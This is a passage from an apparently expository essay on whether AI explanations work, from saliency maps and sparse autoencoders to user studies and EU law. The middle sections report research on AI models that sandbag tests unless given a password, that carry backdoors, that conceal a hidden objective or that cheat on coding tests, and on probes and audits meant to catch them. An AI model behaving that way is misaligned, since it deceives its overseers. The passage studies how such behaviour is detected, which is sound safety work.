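| Untagged X-ray: faulty network's map against normal network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when a faulty network is given a tagged X-ray. But they also highlight it for a network that doesn't use tags, only somewhat less strongly, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a network relies on it. An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged X-rays, where there is no tag to highlight. The blurred background was harder to detect, and all four methods performed poorly on it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

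Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal unknown signals. The bottom row of the table supports this less clearly than they suggest, because the similarity is weak by their own scale for three of the four methods, so the maps from the faulty and normal networks did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and normal models, and argues that some methods may be effective for unknown faults. But an auditor rarely has a fault-free copy of the model for comparison, and a difference between two maps would not tell her what the fault is.

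The 2022 team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been warned about possible faults gave the faulty classifier a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a user-defined concept, so someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

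### What a highlighted watermark is worth

In the best-known success of saliency maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to find an accidental fault, a source tag on horse pictures. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, recreated the situation with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

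Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They gave a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture 92% of the time, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

When a picture had a watermark, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever data the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a misleading cue in training or equally common on cats and dogs explained only 2% or 3%. The team also reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels, instead of bright ones, had high values. The picture stayed the same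 and the networks learned just as well, but one form of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. The attributions seem to have followed the pixel values more than what the network had learned.

The heatmap alone is therefore weak evidence for the horse finding, because it might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier ignored tags. It suggested where to look, and the good evidence came afterwards, when the Berlin team edited the pictures.

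Still, a single-case claim that the watermark affected an output could be true. Networks trained without watermarks were slightly less accurate on pictures that had them (87%, down from 90%), so the watermark must have affected some of their outputs. The experiment undermines the inference from such a claim to a reliance claim, that the network has learned to treat watermarks as a sign of a dog.

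Other recent tests give conflicting results on how well importance scores match what a model relies on. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured square in the corner, using 17 proportions from none to all. As the square became more common in training, more of the method's top-ranked pixels fell inside it. However, the researchers knew where the square was and chose test pictures that contained it. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), face classifiers came to rely more and more on a planted shortcut, so the importance of real concepts should have fallen. One method that explains models through a fixed list of concepts gave them more importance instead (the correlation between their importance and accuracy on ordinary pictures was −0.84). Someone who controls the model or the input can also manipulate attributions.

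### Sparse autoencoders with a known answer

Mechanistic researchers have a similar difficulty, because nobody has a list of a real model's internal features to compare their results with. Their most widely used tool for finding internal features is the sparse autoencoder. It assumes that a layer's activations, a list x of n numbers, are the sum of a few patterns drawn from a much larger stock. It therefore approximates x as

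x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each dⱼ is the pattern for one internal feature, zⱼ is how active that feature is, and m is often 16 to 64 times n. In the bank's network, one applicant's activations might be 0.8 times a "high debts" pattern plus 0.3 times a "new job" pattern, with every other z at zero. Researchers do not choose these patterns. A standard autoencoder learns them by minimising

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (sum of all the zⱼ)

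where a larger λ keeps more of the features switched off. People, or another language model, then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by combining about 20 features from a set of 3,200. As in real models, some features were common and others very rare. Four leading types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

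That pattern is a concern for safety because a dangerous mechanism might be active on very few inputs. The best type recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the failure is not inevitable. Real activations may also be structured differently from the artificial ones, in which case the percentages would not apply to them.

The team next trained autoencoders on real language models but forced the patterns to stay close to their random starting values. These restricted versions did about as well as normal ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the features could be described and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely researchers could use them to edit the model. High scores on those tests therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

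### A comparison with simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on the practical task of recognising when a user of a language model intends harm. The alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags harmful intent if the total exceeds a threshold. The team expected an autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

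They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals) to some harmful prompts, and placed harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters. The test used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost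 relevant information. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in a discussion of the results that the experiment tested a different idea. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not improve such probes on new prompts, because nothing guarantees that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. He is right that the result does not show that the features are false. But anyone monitoring a model for harmful requests has good reason to choose the probe that is more accurate and needs less compute.

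A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for something that someone has already named. The autoencoder found one fault that nobody had named. Its features showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before they could mislead the probes. Finding this fault may not have required an autoencoder, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a comparison on many data sets, reports that simple alternatives were about as good at identifying misleading patterns. The same researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they compared them with a strong alternative.

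### Probes on models with hidden triggers

Probes might still be useful against backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected when "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors, switched to their hidden behaviour. The researchers in such experiments know there is a backdoor, whereas an auditor may not, and must also avoid reporting backdoors in models that have none.

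*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute on detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is during a test. A "red team" prepared five language models, and a "blue team" had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits to confuse the blue team.

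In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three innocent ones. The probes detected deception in a sandbagging model and were better than methods that used only the model's outputs. However, the red team's habits, such as overusing double negatives, also set off the probes, and the blue team found it hard to tell how far to trust the probes.

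In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer to a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But similar training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team's final answers were correct in two of five cases.

The probes in this game were meant to provide evidence for a presence claim, that a model contained a capability it was concealing. The false alarms show that a probe can respond to something that merely accompanies deception in its training examples. The experiment included too few models, and only one blue team, to establish how often probes would succeed in general.

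### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known case of investigators finding a fault they had not been told about comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the systems that rate answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only send it prompts.

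The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Their success supports a presence claim about an objective, which is more than the saliency experiments attempted. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two mattered. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by meaning and needs no access to a model's internals, was a good alternative to the autoencoder. The game also included no models without a planted fault, so a team that assumed there was one could not be wrong.

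Human teams are scarce and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, in which an AI agent does the investigating. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of praising only Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing it, and two methods were used to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

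The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model sets up varied chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
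| A second AI model writes varied openings that the target must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's outputs. Tools that use its internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

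In one case, the agent had to discover, without being told what the fault was, that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two output-based tools, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On a separate task, in which a model conceals a secret word, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 21% accuracy in one setting, against 4% for the best rival internal tool.

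A tool can also produce the right evidence that the agent then doesn't use. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have made better use of those features, so the success rates measure the tool and the agent together.

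### Faults found without a name

So far, mechanistic methods have the better record of finding faults that nobody named in advance, though the comparison is not fair. Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the hidden objective, while participants in the 2022 study who had no warning did not reject the faulty dog classifier. The teams had time for an open investigation, whereas the participants only had to judge a classifier from the explanations they were shown. No experiment described here gave both kinds of method to similar investigators working on the same fault.

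Local explanations have worked better when researchers searched many of them at once. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) credits Lapuschkin and colleagues' clustering of heatmaps with exposing faults without prior knowledge of them. The paper adds a statistical test that divides pictures into blocks and compares how models rank the blocks across a data set. The output-based tools in AuditBench also work by trying many varied inputs. How widely an investigation searches may therefore matter at least as much as whether it looks inside the model. A heatmap of one untagged X-ray can't show that a model relies on tags, and an autoencoder can't expose a fault if the relevant feature is inactive on every prompt the investigator tries.

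Marks disputes that unnamed faults are the main test, and attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to them. He thinks more of it lies in dealing with faults that people know about but cannot isolate with data. His example is a classifier that infers people's occupations from their biographies and is influenced by gender. Researchers used sparse autoencoder features to remove that influence without labelled examples of gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

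For an absence claim, however, unnamed faults are the main problem. In the hardest group of AuditBench models, the agent missed the planted behaviour in 78% of runs, averaged across tools. Finding nothing in a new model with the same method would therefore be very weak evidence that the model was safe. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests address poorly.

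### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these results may mislead if natural faults differ from planted ones, which could be easier to find. Researchers usually plant faults with brief, narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small and interpretable part of the model's internal representations. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be more diffuse. How researchers plant a behaviour also matters, since AuditBench models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations.

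Planted faults could also be harder to find than ones that arise naturally. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team set out to defeat the investigators and trained the models directly to underperform. A model that began to sandbag strategically, without being directly trained to, might write out its strategy where a monitor could read it. But its sandbagging might be harder to train away than that of the password models, which did not resist such training.

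In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from ordinary conversations instead of planting them, and found their causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 answers about a piece of code, for example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

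They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Opus could make up to five calls to an interpretability tool, which was either a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a system that describes activations in words. Opus predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

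Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tool had worked on planted faults. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active inside it even when the conversation doesn't mention it, so an investigator only has to notice what is out of place. In the code example, by contrast, the cause was in the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but did not connect them. The system that describes activations in words explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

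This is good evidence that success on planted faults may not carry over, but it covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded activation patching and other interventions, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Interventions provide much of the best evidence in mechanistic research, including evidence for the attribution graphs. The researchers also used only behaviours whose causes could be revealed by a clean edit to the prompt. Developers use internal tools on released models mainly for questions that can't be checked that way, such as whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested.

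Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which planted faults most resemble the faults of future models. Otherwise, a tool that finds only one kind of planted fault could give auditors false confidence.

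## Studies of people who use explanations

If local explanations are meant to help people, researchers need to test whether people do anything better with them, such as predicting the model's behavior or catching its mistakes.

Much XAI research has aimed at users' trust instead. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, follow DARPA's programme in treating this trust as the field's primary objective, though they doubt the field has achieved it. They distinguish trust (confidence in a system) from reliance (dependence on it in practice). More trust or reliance is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

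### A model with nothing hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model multiplied facts about an apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. Each bathroom, for instance, added $350,000. Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts or eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

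In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Another 252 had no model. If m is the model's prediction, g is a participant's guess at it and e is her own estimate of the price, then |m − g| measures how badly she predicts the model and |m − e| measures how far she departs from its prediction.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's prices. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, although following it would have made their own estimates more accurate. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants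 and prices closer to the US average, had similar results.

Information overload seems to have been the cause. When the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model, and neither improvement required a better explanation.

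The formula was a complete and accurate account of how the model treats every apartment, not a local explanation. No one has produced such an account for a large neural network. As Kästner and Crook would expect, the short version helped people predict the model's outputs. It didn't help them see when the model was wrong, because that required thinking about apartments. The advantage in prediction depended on length, since people who saw all eight amounts predicted the outputs worse than people who saw none.

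### Advice with reasons attached

In many earlier studies, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help when people and the AI can correct each other, so it used examples on which the two were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

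Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations showed no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

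This average conceals two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (On the book reviews, people did slightly better with the explanation when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see.) Suppose the AI is right on a share p of yes-or-no questions, and a person accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Then

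her accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

An explanation that helps a person judge an AI's answers should lead her to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. An explanation that only makes her more compliant leads her to accept more of both. If the AI is right 80% of the time and both acceptance rates rise by five percentage points, she gains four points of accuracy from the right answers and loses one from the wrong answers. Her accuracy rises by three points even though she has become worse at rejecting wrong answers. A small gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that anyone understands the model better.

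Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Participants rated explanations written by a human expert as more helpful than the AI's, but did no better with them.

### The record up to 2026

Newer work has mostly confirmed these results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. The analysis measures each effect as

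(average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |

An effect of 0.09 would be worth about one percentage point if the standard deviation were ten points. Nearly all the benefit comes from the advice itself, and the weakest studies report the largest gains from explaining it. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance.

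The figure for counterfactuals is hardly a fair test of them, because Haag counted only whether people classified cases correctly. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help an applicant contest a decision or get a different one next time. Learning that £45,000 would have secured the loan doesn't help a bank clerk predict whether the applicant will repay it, but the applicant may find it very useful. These experiments do not measure that benefit.

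Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Three quarters of the participants also saw its explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

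Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. An exploratory analysis suggests that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Extreme persuasion worked less well, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues don't expect newer models to change the pattern, but they compared only the texts those models write and did not test how people respond to them.

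Two other trials had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose. The trial was small, and its statistics imply about 27 participants. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations did increase appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

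Explanations can improve understanding without improving decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a language model turned SHAP scores into short stories. Readers understood the model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the scores, but the stories did not change how often they agreed with its decisions. Some of the same researchers found that a simpler aid, telling people how uncertain each prediction was, did improve decisions.

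### Specialists and their tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 data scientists, who might be expected to use explanations more critically than the public. The researchers watched them examine a model that predicted income from US census data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which is simple enough that the effect of each input can be plotted separately. The researchers had prepared six common problems for them to find. In one, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

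On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four noticed something wrong about age 38. Another saw the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The data scientists still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they were not ignoring the charts altogether, but they were about as willing as the others to deploy it. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and roughly two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

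Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research. The survey covered a recent project in which each respondent had explained a model, and respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Goal | Understanding patterns in data 58.8%; trust 58.8%; debugging 52.9%; regulatory compliance 8.8% |
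| Audience | Machine-learning specialists 61.8%; experts in other fields 50.0%; non-experts 29.4% |
| Method | Feature attribution 70.6%; counterfactual explanations 26.5%; mechanistic interpretability 11.8% |
| Check on correctness | Comparison with expert knowledge 44.1%; quantitative measure 35.3%; user study 11.8% |

Another 23.5% of respondents did not check whether their explanations were faithful to the model. Most of this group assumed the explanations were faithful because they matched what the respondents expected. Data scientists who accept a chart because it looks plausible make the same mistake. More than three quarters of respondents said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, yet 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Srinivas (2026) writes in the essay *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that researchers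 have no way to quantify the benefits they report.

The percentages are rough, because 8.8% of 34 people is three people. About 70% of respondents were academics, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, so the results can't be used to estimate how common any practice is in industry. Still, twice as many respondents were explaining models to machine-learning specialists as to non-experts, which suggests that the usual picture of XAI as a service to the public is incomplete.

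### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned a human test in the title or abstract. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. Of those 128, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants only whether the method seemed explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one.

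The true share is probably higher, because the search left out workshop papers and a paper that describes its user study only in the main text would not be among the 253. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a systematic review, found 229 experiments with human participants, and Moshkovitz and colleagues report that about 11% of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences claim a user study. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people. That would still be very little for a field that justifies its methods by their value to users.

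### Whether mechanistic accounts help investigators

Mechanistic researchers usually test their explanations on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, requires a mechanistic explanation to predict new examples and to be testable by interventions. An explanation could meet both requirements without helping anyone who reads it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had AI agents explain the parts of 84 partly artificial circuits and scored the explanations against known descriptions. A high score shows that an explanation is correct, but not that an investigator could use it to predict the model's behavior or repair the model.

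The two auditing games come closest to testing mechanistic tools on people. But nobody measured how well the teams that found the hidden objective would have done without sparse autoencoders, and neither game tested whether an explanation of a circuit helps. AuditBench and the study by Karvonen and colleagues made controlled comparisons, but with AI investigators.

A trial with people could borrow the design of the apartment experiments. One group of investigators would receive an account of a circuit, another feature attributions, and a third could only query the model. All three groups would then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, look for inputs on which it fails, and try to correct it. Sawant and Krejčí note that the strongest circuit accounts concern narrow behaviours in small models, so a trial would have to start with those. The early evidence on correcting models is discouraging,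 as Moshkovitz and colleagues cite research in which explanations from sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods for steering a model's behaviour.

Their criticism exempts research on model internals that mainly seeks scientific understanding. That is reasonable, since a biologist need not show that patients understand a cell. The exemption no longer applies when someone cites a circuit as a reason to deploy a model, because a person then has to draw the right conclusion from the circuit. With a compact proof, however, an investigator can rely on the proof if it is correct, even if she does not understand the mechanism.

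### What a persuaded user can vouch for

Over-trust in a single case is different from false assurance about a model. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read X-rays and relies on doctors to catch its mistakes. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis because the highlighted area looks convincing, the patient may be harmed, even if the hospital has measured the AI's error rate correctly. This is a safety problem in its own right, and experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues suggest that explanations can make it worse. The hospital could ask doctors for their own opinion first, or flag unusual X-rays, as in the apartment experiments.

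False assurance happens earlier, when the hospital adopts an AI because the heatmaps it examined looked sensible, even though the AI relies on tags. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues made this kind of mistake. Asking each doctor for an opinion first would not reveal that reliance.

A user's confidence in an explanation doesn't support any of the five kinds of claim about a model. People can accept an explanation that misstates which inputs mattered, even for a single case. But users can contribute facts that the model lacks. If a bank's explanation cites an income of £3,000 and the applicant earns £30,000, she can show that the bank's record is wrong without knowing anything about the network.

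Users' measured performance is better evidence than their confidence, but it depends on both the people and the model. An employer could use the 89% accuracy on beer reviews to estimate roughly how well similar workers would do with the same AI on similar reviews, but the figure doesn't support any claim about what the model contains.

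## What the law asks to have explained

European Union law specifies what companies must explain about their AI systems, and to whom. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems and the companies that build or use them. These laws give only limited support to the idea that regulators mainly want explanations of single outputs, which people often seem to assume when they link XAI with compliance.

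### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them significantly. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but is not binding.

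In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave no right to have a particular decision explained. On their reading, a bank had to explain how its scoring worked in general, but not why it refused our applicant. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights. They also doubted that anyone could separate general explanations from particular ones, since a person who knows how a system treats its inputs can work out what it did with hers. That is true in principle, but few applicants could work this out themselves.

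### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. The agency had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But that score indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

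An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information. She challenged this, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check all this.

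The Court of Justice instead held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not easily understand either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

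A company that thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The ruling on formulas matches Gilpin and colleagues' point that a complete explanation may be impossible to understand. The Court's suggestion also resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Russell in the same year that they denied the right existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the European right now has content and that India has no such right.

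The phrase "actually applied" affects which methods a company can safely use. The explanation CK received was inadequate partly because it did not match the assessment that led to the refusal. LIME could create a similar problem, since its simple formula may fit the bank's model poorly. A counterfactual is safer in this respect because it comes from running the real model.

A circuit diagram would probably fail for the same reason as the formula if the bank sent it to the applicant without explanation. But the bank could state the finding plainly, such as "we lower the score of anyone whose debts exceed 27% of their income". That would describe the procedure better than the £45,000 figure. A mechanistic finding could therefore satisfy the GDPR, although the bank could also comply without one.

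### What a counterfactual should come with

A correct counterfactual can still mislead the person who acts on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whom a bank advises to reapply with $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her and that being two years older would make no difference. The bank's model might violate both assumptions, and she has no way to find out.

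Günther and colleagues propose that companies add a card saying where the advice holds. If f is the model, t is the score needed for a loan and x′ is the counterfactual, the company looks for limits l and u on either side of x′ such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u.

Their example comes from a simple model trained on German credit data. The card tells the applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, or any larger amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account. It warns that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision.

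This is a bound, which is easy to read off a small decision tree but hard to prove for a large network. So an explanation that a lay person can rely on may require knowing how the model treats many inputs besides hers. The Court of Justice did not ask for such a guarantee, and a company can probably comply without one.

### The AI Act's different recipients

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) classifies the duties to explain these systems by whether they concern one output, the whole system or both. The table follows this classification and adds the kind of claim each duty mainly calls for.

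| Provision | Recipient | Object | Main kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | The person affected | One decision, and the system's role in it | Single-case |
| Article 13 | The deployer | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its outputs | Measured performance |
| Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | The system's limits, and outputs they may need to override | Measured performance; single-case |
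| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities checking compliance | The whole system's design, logic and performance | Measured performance; reliance |

Measured performance, such as an error rate on test data, is not one of the five kinds of claim. It would count as a bound only if someone guaranteed that the rate would stay within a limit.

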